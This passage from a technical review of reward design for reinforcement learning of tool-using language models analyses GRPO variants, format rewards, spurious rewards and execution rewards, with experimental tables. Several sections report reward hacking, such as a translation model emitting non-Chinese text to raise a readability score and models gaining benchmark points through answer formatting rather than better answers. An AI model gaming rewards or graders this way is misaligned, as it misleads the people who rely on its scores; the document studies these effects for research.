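F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the learner reduces the value of each later reward. Over T steps the discounted extra rewards telescope, meaning that the potential added at one step cancels the potential subtracted at the next:

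F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_{T−1} = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever a task can end, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the learner started, so every policy, or rule for choosing actions, gains or loses the same amount. The best policy therefore remains the best, and near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other addition, except one that rescales the original reward, may make a worse policy the best one unless the designer knows more about the task.

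A bonus for code that runs does not have this form. One could try to put it in this form by treating the conversation so far as the state and setting its potential to 0.3 times the share of blocks that ran. With γ = 1, the step rewards would add up to the potential at the end of the rollout. The theorem requires that final potential to be zero, so training would have to subtract the bonus when the rollout finished. Tool-R1 and similar designs do not subtract it, so two rollouts that start from the same question can end with different extra totals. This is why the cautious program could beat the ambitious one above.

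Even without the guarantee, the bonus is not always harmful. A policy that answered every question correctly and never crashed would be the best policy with or without the bonus. But when the model has to trade correctness against clean execution, as small models on hard tasks often must, the bonus changes which policy is best.

A true potential-based reward would not solve the problem for ordinary GRPO either. All rollouts in a group begin with the same question, so with γ = 1 the shaping adds the same constant to each total, and the constant cancels from every advantage just as a saturated format reward does. Such shaping could guide the model only in a method that gives separate credit to individual steps. Wang's prediction reward looked like potential-based shaping, but its potential depended on the agent's own predictions, so the theorem did not cover it. Its sum over an episode could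 never exceed 0.1, but the normalization acted on the separate steps, so the small total did not limit the reward's effect on training.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Other researchers have left the rewards alone and changed the normalization. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, first worked out how much influence each reward has when GRPO adds several together. For uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

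σ_i / σ

where σ_i is the standard deviation of that reward and σ the standard deviation of the total. Influence therefore follows how much a reward varies, and its nominal size matters only through that variation.

For example, suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and the model succeeds in 5% of rollouts. The outcome reward has a standard deviation of 0.22. A bonus of 0.3 that half the rollouts receive has a standard deviation of 0.15, so it has more than two-thirds of the outcome reward's influence despite being less than a third as large. At a success rate of 1%, the outcome reward's standard deviation falls to 0.10 and the bonus has more influence. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not change this balance, because the division scales both terms equally.

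MO-GRPO, the method proposed by Ichihara and colleagues, normalizes each reward within the group before adding them, so that uncorrelated rewards have equal influence whatever their scale. They tested it on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. After GRPO training to translate English into Chinese, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model produced text that was not Chinese in 68.7% of cases, up from 14.7% before training, because such text scored well on readability. With MO-GRPO, the figure was 5.6%. A language model judge preferred the GRPO model's translations to the original model's 33.2% of the time, and the MO-GRPO model's 71.7% of the time.

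Adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language worked almost as well as MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added this penalty to the reward, GRPO's rate of non-Chinese output fell to 1.2%, and the judge preferred its translations 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO. In another test, they estimated each reward's mean and spread once, before training, and kept them fixed. This also prevented the hacking, so a sensible scale for each reward may matter more than the normalization method.

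Giving rewards equal influence can leave a model with little improvement when the rewards conflict. On a general instruction-following task, one reward was a quality score from a model that tends to score long answers higher, and the other favoured answers of a set length. After training with MO-GRPO, a Qwen model's quality score was 5.51, almost unchanged from 5.55 before training. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right behaviour when both rewards are important. For tool use it would be a poor result, because tidy code matters only as a means to a correct answer. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest adding weights after the normalization.

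*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, which normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the weighted results, and then normalizes the sums across the whole training batch. In the paper's motivating example, a group has two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one rollout earns neither reward, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other earns one reward or both. (The paper uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts.) Before the batch step, GDPO gives ±0.71 when the rollouts differ on one reward and ±1.41 when they differ on both.

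GDPO does add detail, but less than Liu and colleagues suggest. They describe three rollouts with equal total rewards, in which the first two earn one of two rewards and the third earns the other. They state that GDPO would give these rollouts non-zero advantages. With equal weights, the advantages would be zero, because the two rewards are exact opposites in that group and their normalized values cancel.

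Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on the tool-calling task from *ToolRL*, with the same format and correctness rewards. They trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with four rollouts per question and evaluated them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls. The results are averages over five runs:

| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
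| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO improved accuracy by 2.6 points on the smaller model and 1.7 on the larger. Some of this gain may come simply from giving format more weight relative to correctness. Under GRPO, the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, whereas GDPO gives the two equal influence when both vary. Comparing GDPO with GRPO at a higher format weight would show how much of the gain comes from GDPO's finer advantages.

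In the run without the division, the model never learned the format, yet its accuracy was within a point of ordinary GRPO's. So on this benchmark, a model could make correct calls without the prescribed structure, and most of the accuracy did not come from good format. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to learn the format to unstable training. A simpler explanation is that the division had been amplifying the format reward in groups where correctness was nearly tied, and that without it the format reward was too weak relative to the correctness reward. If so, the models trained with the division learned the format through the same mechanism that ruined Wang's agents.

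Liu and colleagues also directly tested the effect of lowering a weight. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by less than half a percentage point under GRPO and by at most 1.3 points under GDPO. The share changed clearly only when the weight was cut to 0.25. They explain that the length reward is easier to earn, and the model learns the easier reward first whatever its weight.

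A third experiment, on programming problems, included a reward for code that compiles and runs without an error. Under GDPO, this reward cut the share of programs with errors on all four test sets, for instance from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests. The share of test cases passed also fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. Under GRPO, errors fell similarly, but the pass rate rose on three of the four sets. Separate normalization gives a reward for running code as much influence as a reward for correct code unless the designer sets a lower weight, and here training seems to have traded some correctness for fewer errors.

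This is why the placement of the weight matters. A coefficient inside the reward has no effect under GDPO, because the first normalization removes it. A weight applied after that normalization still has an effect in a group where every rollout fails. With a weight of 0.1 on execution, the four wrong rollouts from the earlier example would have advantages of +0.06 and −0.17 before the batch step, which are small compared with the advantages in groups that differ in correctness. GRPO does not offer this control. However, the batch step can partly undo the weighting. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with a single reward, if only M of B groups contain any differences, the batch step multiplies their advantages by √(B/M). If no group in the batch differed in correctness, the step would cancel the execution weight entirely.

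Rewards can also be correlated. Code that parses is more likely to run, so normalizing the parsing and execution rewards separately counts much of the same quality twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* accounts for this correlation when it combines the rewards. *CorrGRPO* (2026) offers another correction that can be added to GDPO's batch step, but does not claim that it always improves on GDPO.

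Independent results for separate normalization have been less favourable than those in the original papers. In Wang's household tasks, a version of GDPO with the prediction reward capped at its small weight avoided the collapse but scored 27.9% and 32.1%, both below the matching baselines. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, reports four variants of GDPO, none of which beat a baseline that kept correctness dominant. This evidence is thin because one variant ran out of memory and another crashed or became unstable. The paper concludes that the correctness signal became diluted in the plain version, which had five rewards, as one would expect if the four auxiliary rewards each had as much influence as the correctness reward.

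## What happens when correct format is rewarded

The experiments on separate normalization took their task and rewards from *ToolRL*, which also directly varied the balance between format and correctness. Qian and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models on 4,000 examples. Half came from ToolACE, where only some requests need a tool. A quarter came from a version of the Hammer dataset that replaces tool and parameter names with random labels, so the model has to rely on their descriptions. The remaining quarter came from xLAM, where a request may need several calls at once. The researchers split longer dialogues into single steps, so each example asks for one response and has a reference response to compare it with. Training lasted just over 100 steps, with four rollouts per example.

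### Changing the weight of format

The correctness reward in *ToolRL* measures agreement with the reference calls, not a final outcome. The model earns up to 1 point for choosing the right tools, up to 1 point per reference call for the parameter names, and 1 point for each matching parameter value. The total is then rescaled:

R_correct = 6 × (points earned / points available) − 3

Suppose the reference is a weather lookup with the city set to Paris and the unit set to Celsius, for a maximum of 4 points. A call with the right tool and city but the unit set to Fahrenheit earns 3 points, for a reward of 1.5. A call that leaves out the unit earns 2.5 points, for a reward of 0.75. Correct format adds 1 to the reward. Because the reference determines which fields the response needs, the format reward also provides some signal about whether to call a tool.

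On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, this training raised accuracy from 19.41% to 46.20% for the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 33.04% to 52.98% for the 3-billion model and from 41.97% to 58.38% for the 7-billion model. The Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 22.09% to 44.10%. None of the experiments removes the format reward, so they cannot show whether it contributed to these gains. They do show what happened when its weight changed:

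| Reward | Format range / correctness range | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 / 6 | 46.20% | 52.98% | 44.10% |
| Equal maximums | 1 / 2 | 39.47% | 51.76% | 42.47% |
| Abrupt change at step 30 | 1 / 2, then 0.5 / 6 | 38.85% | 50.66% | 41.33% |
| Gradual change | 4 / 4, moving to 2 / 6 | 45.71% | 53.81% | 46.85% |

In the second row, the maximum scores for format and correctness are both 1. This triples the weight of format relative to correctness, and accuracy fell for all three models. Qian and colleagues conclude that correctness should count for more.

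Most of the 1.5B model's drop in score came from one skill, recognizing that none of the available tools fits a request. Its score on that test fell from 56.44% to 16.44% because it made calls when it should have declined. Its score on the benchmark's "live" questions, which also include such requests, fell from 60.73% to 45.45%. The quality of its calls barely changed, with scores going from 77.96% to 78.56% for call structure and from 76.98% to 75.50% for calls that the benchmark executes. It is unclear why a heavier format reward would cause these unneeded calls, since a response without a call has a required format too.

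The other two rows make format's weight a less likely explanation. After step 30, the abrupt schedule gave format only half its original weight relative to correctness, yet all three models did worse than with equal maximums. The gradual schedule gave format more weight than the equal-maximums run for the first two-thirds of training, yet every model scored higher with it than with equal maximums, and two of the three scored higher than with the original reward. Qian and colleagues say this schedule returns format to its original scale, but their formula ends with a range of 2, twice the original. They conclude that gradual changes suit training better than abrupt ones. They may be right, but they report no repeated runs, and most of the differences are only one to three points.

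Two results suggest that chance could explain even the larger differences. First, the 1.5B model lost its ability to decline under almost every change to its training, related to format or not. For example, it scored 18.09% on that test when Qian's group kept the rewards but trained with PPO, an older method that estimates advantages with a second trained model instead of a group of rollouts. The model seems prone to calling a tool for everything, and the original run may have avoided this by chance. Second, in the GDPO experiments, which averaged five runs, the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models started from nearly the same scores as Qian's but reached only 30.2% and 39.2% with plain GRPO, 16 and 14 points below Qian's results. The two sets of experiments may differ in their details, but these gaps are larger than any effect in the table.

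### Partial credit, longer reasoning and supervised training

Qian and colleagues also made the correctness reward stricter in stages, until only an exact match with the whole reference earned credit. Under the strictest reward, accuracy was 36.72% for the 1.5B Qwen model, 51.40% for the 3B model and 35.95% for the Llama model, all below the original results. The Llama model lost accuracy mainly in the calls themselves, and its score for call structure fell from 74.38% to 52.00%.

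Partial credit therefore seems to help, and the format reward may be part of the reason. When only a perfect call counts as correct, more groups contain responses that all get the same correctness score, and the format reward alone then determines their advantages. Partial credit breaks many of these ties in favour of better calls. Tool-N1, which *MATCH* (2026) contrasts with *ToolRL*, nevertheless uses an all-or-nothing reward.

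A program can measure the length of a model's reasoning, like its format, without knowing the correct answer. Rewarding length with a bonus of up to 1 for a reasoning section of 512 tokens was less successful. The models wrote more, but accuracy fell to 33.23% for the 1.5B Qwen model and 48.89% for the 3B model, and rose only slightly, to 44.98%, for the Llama model. Raising the target length during training lowered the three scores to 28.51%, 48.24% and 43.15%.

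Format does not seem to have been the main obstacle for the four models Qian's group trained, because teaching it before reinforcement learning made their results worse. The group fine-tuned each model on 400 worked examples, which they found enough for it to learn the call format, and then ran GRPO. The fine-tuning raised the 3B model's training rewards, but all four models scored lower on all three of the paper's benchmarks than they did without it. On the function-calling leaderboard, the drop ranged from 1.6 points for Llama to 19.1 points for the 7B Qwen model.

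Qian and colleagues suspect that the supervised stage led the models to memorize. The 7B model's accuracy on Bamboogle, a set of questions that take several searches, fell from 69.6% to 28.8% after the supervised stage, before reinforcement learning began. GRPO then raised it only to 29.6%, compared with 72.0% when the supervised stage was skipped. Supervised training sometimes helped, however. With 4,000 supervised examples, the Llama model reached 45.50% on the function-calling leaderboard, slightly above its result without them. Under PPO, the 400 examples improved all four models on API-Bank, another tool-calling benchmark.

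### Search agents and base models

For search agents, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, made twelve direct comparisons of training with and without a format reward. Jin had earlier led the work on Search-R1, which trained models to use a search engine with an outcome reward alone. The follow-up adds a check that the reasoning, searches and answer appear in the right tags. Its reward has four cases, which amount to a weighted sum:

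R = (1 − λ) × correct + λ × format

The format and correctness terms are each 0 or 1. The weight λ was 0.2 for the models with 3 and 14 billion parameters, so format counted a quarter as much as correctness. It was 0.4 for the 7-billion model, so format counted two-thirds as much.

Jin and colleagues trained both base models, which have learned only to continue text, and "instruct" versions, which have had further training to follow instructions. The table gives the average share of correct answers on seven question-answering datasets, without and with the format reward:

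| Size and method | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 30.3% → 38.9% | 32.5% → 33.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 31.2% → 38.2% | 33.6% → 31.9% |
| 7B, PPO | 43.1% → 43.4% | 38.5% → 37.0% |
| 7B, GRPO | 35.0% → 42.0% | 39.6% → 37.8% |
| 14B, PPO | 47.9% → 45.9% | 43.3% → 45.6% |
| 14B, GRPO | 46.2% → 49.1% | 44.6% → 47.1% |

They write that the format reward consistently improves performance, especially for base models. The table supports only the part about base models. Five of the six base models improved, and the average gain across all six was 4.0 points. Only three of the six instruct models improved, and their average change was 0.1 points. The difference makes sense because base models often fail to write search requests that the software can recognize, and instruct models need less help with that.

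Jin's group also varied the format reward's weight for the 7B base model under PPO. A very small weight had little effect. Larger weights made training converge faster, but a very large one lowered the final score. At the weight they used, the format reward raised the final score by only 0.3 points in this setting.

Jin and colleagues also gave a further bonus of 0.1 to wrong answers in the right format when the search results contained the correct answer. This bonus is more closely related to the task than a format reward is, but it lowered the average score in three of four comparisons, by as much as 4.9 points. They conclude that the outcome reward already encourages useful searches.

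Rewarding format had worse results in experiments on mathematics without tools. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models from several families, normally with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For two of the models, they also tested a reward of −1 for any response without the required format, such as a final answer in a box. With this penalty, Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B could already follow the format and did well at first, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became shorter.

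Zeng and colleagues argue that strict format rules restrict exploration. A weak base model may solve a problem but fail to box the answer, and the penalty then discourages the reasoning that worked. The reward they tested is especially severe because it scores a correct answer outside the box (−1) below a wrong answer inside it (0). The experiment is strong evidence against such a penalty, but weaker evidence about a format bonus too small to raise a wrong answer's score above a correct one's.

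A malformed search request prevents the model from getting information, while a missing box affects only grading. A search agent therefore has more to gain from learning the format than a model that reasons without tools. But rewarding format does not always help in tool use. *FrameThinker* (2025), which trains an agent to inspect frames of long videos, dropped a large format reward because the model learned to answer at once instead of risking a malformed action.

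Zeng's results on supervised training agree with Qian's. Zeng's team trained a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters on short worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Its accuracy started higher than the base model's but levelled off lower, and with more supervised steps it levelled off lower still.

### Training on format alone

Removing the outcome reward isolates the effect of the format reward. A small experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer between tags, and the reward depended only on the tags. The share of responses with correct format rose from 0.438 to 0.967 within 20 steps and reached 1.000 by step 60. Accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.060 within 20 steps and was 0.025 after 100 steps. The accuracy measure took the last number in the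 response, with or without tags, so the drop was not due to a failure to extract the answers.

Two companion runs used other rewards on the same task:

| Reward | Correct format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Answer only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 0.7 × answer + 0.3 × format | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

The combined reward prevented the collapse. Adding the format term preserved the format and left accuracy close to that of the answer-only run. These results come from one run per reward, a very small model and 50 evaluation problems, so only the collapse is large enough to take seriously.

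By contrast, a much larger model improved when rewarded for format alone. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with several spurious rewards, which contain little or no information about the right answer. Rewarding any response that contained a non-empty box raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by 13.8 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo models generally gained little from spurious rewards, and some got worse.

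The gain from rewarding correct format shouldn't be credited entirely to learning the format, because random rewards raised accuracy more. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points when each response had a 50% chance of earning a reward regardless of its content, and by 24.1 points when wrong answers were rewarded. The training must have been bringing out an ability the model already had.

Shao and colleagues point to the model's habit of reasoning in Python without running the code. Before training, 65% of its responses to MATH-500 did this, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of responses that used Python to about 90% or more. If accuracy within each kind of response stayed the same, an increase from 65% to 90% would add 0.25 × (60.9 − 28.0) = 8.2 points, more than half of the 13.8-point gain from the format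 reward. Even an increase to 100% would add only 11.5 points, so accuracy within at least one kind of response must have improved too.

This explanation does not fit every case. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that format and random rewards hardly changed how often Qwen2.5-7B used code on logic puzzles. It also found that, on two kinds of task, uninformative rewards helped a Llama model that almost never reasoned in code.

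Researchers also disagree about how an uninformative reward could strengthen a useful habit. GRPO uses clipping, which limits how much one update can change the probability of each token. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that clipping favours behaviours the model already prefers, even when the rewards are random. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the effect to contamination, the presence of test problems in the model's training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, while random and incorrect rewards gave unstable results.

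There is considerable evidence of contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Shao's results on the 2025 AIME competition, which is newer than the models, also fit this account. Rewards other than the correct answer changed accuracy there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But contamination may not be the full explanation, since *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, 2026) offers a model of how such rewards can help without it. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open.

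A format-only reward can accompany both the small model's collapse and the large model's gain because it gives every response with the right tags the same score. Accuracy therefore depends on what else changes as the tags become more common. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a successful style of reasoning also became more common. The 0.5B model had no comparable style, and its reward did not favor correct working. Once the format reward saturated, training had no signal that could restore the lost accuracy.

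### Better answers or answers the grader can read

A rising score can also mean that the grader now finds answers it previously missed. Most evaluations use an extractor, a program that searches the response for the final answer. If the extractor looks only inside a box, a model can improve its score by putting the same answers inside it.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this effect by scoring stored responses twice, once with extractors copied from public code and once with an extractor that also accepts answers stated in the text. The gain under the second extractor reflects better answers, and Lyu calls the rest format gain. On 500 science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by 30.6 points after reinforcement learning when only boxed answers counted, but by 9.8 points when the same responses were scored with the more flexible extractor. The format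 gain was therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the original improvement.

Across four pairs of 7B models before and after training, scores on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics rose by an average of 22.5 points with the public extractors. With the flexible extractor, they rose by only 4.0 points, so 82% of the reported gain was format gain. To check the extractor, Lyu had separate language models read a sample of the responses, which put the share at 77%. Asking for a boxed answer in the prompt lowered the share only from 82% to 79%.

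Three of the four trained models came from the *SimpleRL-Zoo* project, whose standard reward has no format term. Rewarding correct answers was evidently enough to teach these models where to put them, since 58.3% of the trained models' readable answers came in responses with a box, compared with 26.6% of the base models'. An evaluation can therefore include format gain even when the training reward has no format term.

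The size of the effect depends on the extractor and the model. On the same ARC-Challenge responses, the gain was only 1.0 point with an extractor that also looks for letters in the text. For a 32B Qwen model trained with a different method, format gain made up about 2% of the total, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked. On ordinary mathematics problems, both the base and the trained 7B models boxed almost every answer, so extractors that read the last box found hardly any format gain.

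Lyu also describes three related studies from 2026. Du and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly strengthened formatting features in their model, and that accuracy rose far more under strict than lenient grading. Chang and colleagues found that most of the improvement under a strict grader came from answers that a lenient grader already accepted. When Wang and Heckel adapted both the base and trained models to a benchmark's format before comparing them, most of the difference disappeared.

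The GSM8K experiment is a small example of this. When the reward required the correct answer inside the tags, accuracy under that rule rose from 0.100 to 0.270. Accuracy rose only from 0.265 to 0.282 when the last number in the response was scored instead, so the model had mostly learned to tag answers it could already produce.

Comparison with a fair baseline can reveal some of these gains without rescoring. In an essay that questions the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples. The examples show the original model the expected format without training it.

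Writing readable calls is part of the skill of using tools. In Qian and colleagues' tests, the untrained 1.5B model scored 16.00% for call structure but 82.49% for declining when no tool fits, as one would expect of a model that rarely writes a readable call. Training raised the structure score to 77.96%, a useful improvement even if much of it was in form.

For a search agent, the format reward covers both the search requests and the final answer, so a higher score could come from better searching or from answers that are easier to extract. In Jin's experiments, the 3B base model under PPO improved by 2.0 to 2.4 points on the three datasets of simpler questions and by 8.7 to 23.5 points on the four that require combining several facts. If easier extraction were the only cause, scores on the simpler questions should have risen by a similar amount, so the model probably learned to search better.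 The 7B base model under GRPO improved more evenly, by 5.4 to 7.2 points on the simpler sets and 5.1 to 10.7 on the others, and easier extraction could explain more of that gain. Rescoring both models' stored responses with a more flexible extractor, as Lyu did, would separate the two effects.

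## What happens when running code is rewarded

A correctly formatted tool call can still crash when it runs. Execution rewards target this failure directly, and two experiments on agents that use code as a tool compare training with and without them. Zhang and colleagues found a small gain from rewarding code that parses and runs, while Li and colleagues found no gain from penalizing code that fails.

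### Two direct tests

Zhang's group built up Tool-R1 one component at a time from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, testing each version on GAIA. The reported percentages fit a test set of 165 questions, so they convert into numbers of correct answers:

| Training | Level 1 (of 53) | Level 2 (of 86) | Level 3 (of 26) | Total (of 165) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8 | 0 | 17 (10.30%) |
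| Plain GRPO | 8 | 7 | 0 | 15 (9.09%) |
| + only moderately difficult questions | 14 | 13 | 0 | 27 (16.36%) |
| + parse and execution rewards | 16 | 14 | 1 | 31 (18.79%) |
| + reuse of stored rollouts | 15 | 14 | 1 | 30 (18.18%) |
| + replacement of stored rollouts that are too easy or too hard | 16 | 15 | 1 | 32 (19.39%) |

The parse and execution rewards added four correct answers, compared with twelve from choosing better training questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the rewards enabled the model to solve Level 3 problems for the first time, but it solved only one, as did an untrained Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters.

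A gain of four questions is too small to rule out chance. Zhang's group reports no repeated runs or error margins, and the model answered with some randomness (a sampling temperature of 0.6), so it could score differently on a second pass. With 165 questions, the standard error of each score is about 3 percentage points, more than the 2.4-point gain. Even in the most favourable case, where the rewards turned four wrong answers into right ones and changed nothing else, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.125. The last two rows changed the total by one and two questions, although reusing rollouts was mainly meant to save time, and it cut training from 41.5 to 22.3 hours.

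The ablation also leaves out how often the code ran with and without the rewards, so it is unclear whether the four extra answers came from fewer crashes.

Li's group tested its penalty of 0.5 on a Qwen2.5-Math model with 1.5 billion parameters and a limit of one tool call per response. Accuracy was no better than in training without the penalty, and the group left it out of its main experiments. Allowing a second tool call raised average accuracy by about 2 points but slowed training from 237 to 288 seconds per step.

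The paper suggests that the penalty may have encouraged the model to write overly simple code, which crashes less but solves fewer problems. It did not measure code length or complexity in that run, so this is a guess, but the arithmetic of the reward supports it.

### When writing code pays

Suppose that a response without code is correct with probability q. Li's scheme pays +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the expected reward is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. Now suppose that writing code raises the probability of a correct answer by Δ, and that the code fails with probability p. The expected reward becomes

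2(q + Δ) − 1 − 0.5p

Writing code therefore increases the expected reward only if 2Δ > 0.5p, or Δ > p/4. If 40% of the programs fail, code must raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. Without the penalty, any increase would be enough.

Δ is an average that includes the responses in which the code failed. If a failed program neither helps nor hurts, all of the improvement has to come from the programs that run, and each of those must help more:

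| Code that fails | Average improvement needed | Improvement needed when the code runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 20% | 5 points | 6.3 points |
| 40% | 10 points | 16.7 points |
| 60% | 15 points | 37.5 points |

The penalty is thus most discouraging when a model is still bad at writing code, which is when it most needs practice.

The same calculation applies to the choice between two programs. If an ambitious program fails to run 40% of the time and a simple one 10%, the ambitious program's solve rate must be at least 7.5 percentage points higher for it to match the simple program's average reward. Below that margin, training with the penalty would favour the simple program, as Li and colleagues suspected.

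Under GRPO, the pressure to avoid code that fails is stronger on hard problems. Li's group sampled 16 responses per problem. If all 16 are wrong and six contain code that failed, their rewards differ only by the penalty. Those six get an advantage of −1.29 and the other ten get +0.77, even if the failed programs came closer to a solution.

Tool-R1 gives its auxiliary terms more relative weight but penalizes a risky call less. Its model submits the answer through code, so submitting it at once is the safest way to get the full 0.6. If the model first makes n other calls, each failing with probability p, it loses about 0.3 × np/(n + 1) on average. One extra call with a 40% failure rate therefore increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 6 percentage points, compared with 10 under Li's penalty.

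The difference grows with the number of calls. Li's penalty applies to any response that contains failing code, even if the model repairs it. With four calls that each fail 20% of the time, 59% of responses would contain a failure, and the calls would have to raise accuracy by almost 15 points to offset the lost reward. Under Tool-R1's averaged reward, they would have to raise it by about 5 points.

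### Learning to write working code from the answer reward

In Li's default runs, which rewarded only the answer, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% over the first 100 steps. The share of executed programs that ran without an error also rose, so the model was already learning to write executable code, even without the penalty.

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in a much larger model. They first trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters on worked solutions in which code replaced manual calculations. They then used reinforcement learning with PPO and a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. They left out an executability reward to limit reward hacking and encourage more varied problem-solving.

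The first version of *ReTool* (2025) reports that nearly 98% of responses contained code by the end of training, and that the average number of lines of code had grown almost fivefold. The number of correct pieces of code on the test problems rose from about 1,000 to 5,000. The model learned to fix its own errors, such as calling a function without defining it in the same program. These corrections peaked early and then became less common, which Feng's group attributes to the model writing more programs correctly the first time. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition reached 67.0%, compared with 40.9% after the supervised stage alone and 40.0% for a model trained by reinforcement learning without tools.

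This is close to the opposite of the overly simple code that Li and colleagues feared. However, Feng's group did not train a version with an executability reward, so the experiment shows only that longer, working programs can develop without one, not that adding one would have been harmful.

Feng and colleagues also tracked whether the last piece of code in each response ran. The share that ran stayed close to 100% in correct responses but declined during training in incorrect ones. They conclude that executability affects the final result, but a selection effect could produce the same decline. As the model improves, the problems it still gets wrong are increasingly the hardest ones, which need longer programs that are more likely to fail.

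Learning from the answer alone can be slow to start. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) trained base models to use Python for mathematics with an outcome reward and no supervised examples, a method it calls ZeroTIR. The share of responses with code fell at first and then rose. The break-even condition may explain the fall. While the programs are still poor, Δ can be negative, so writing code lowers the expected reward even without a penalty. A penalty for failures would deepen the fall, whereas a bonus for working code might help the model keep writing code until its programs improve.

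One of the ZeroTIR runs seems never to have recovered from the dip. By the end, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a limit of two calls wrote almost no code (0.07 on the paper's measure of code use). Its average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 10.3%, about the same as the 10.6% of a model trained without the tool. With a limit of four calls, the code-use measure was 2.16 and average accuracy was 16.3%. An execution reward might have helped the first run, but the paper did not test one.

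Even with the successful ZeroTIR models, more than 90% of the correct responses that contained code ran only one program, although the limits often allowed more. The paper suggests that early attempts to run several programs earned poor rewards because the code was bad, so the models learned to run a single effective program.

### Accuracy can rise while more code fails

Answer accuracy and code reliability improved together in the experiments of Li and of Feng. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) used the same answer-only reward to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, gradually raising the limit on tool calls from two to four. In this experiment, accuracy kept improving, but the share of code that ran rose for about 100 steps and then fell steadily.

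They examined the trained model's answers to 60 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each:

| | Correct responses (345) | Incorrect responses (615) |
|---|---|---|
| All code ran | 60.6% | 36.0% |
| At least one program failed | 39.4% | 64.0% |
| The last program ran | 65.5% | 40.2% |
| Average number of programs | 1.47 | 2.11 |

By these figures, responses were correct more often when all their code ran (about 49%, compared with 26% for the others), but just over half of the responses with working code were still wrong. Bai and colleagues argue that such code can mislead because the model accepts a result that looks valid and stops checking.

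They also argue that failures can be useful, since an error message prompts the model to revise its program. The table gives limited support for this, because an early program failed and the last one ran in only about 5% of correct responses. In another 34.5%, the last program failed, so the model must have found the answer by written reasoning or from the output of an earlier program. A penalty for failing code would have lowered the reward for both kinds of response.

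### How much a crash costs

The value of an execution reward depends on how many wrong answers crashes actually cause. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THOR*, give counts for a system that solves mathematics problems with Python:

| | Code ran | Code failed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3,950 | 139 |
| Wrong answer | 1,549 | 318 |

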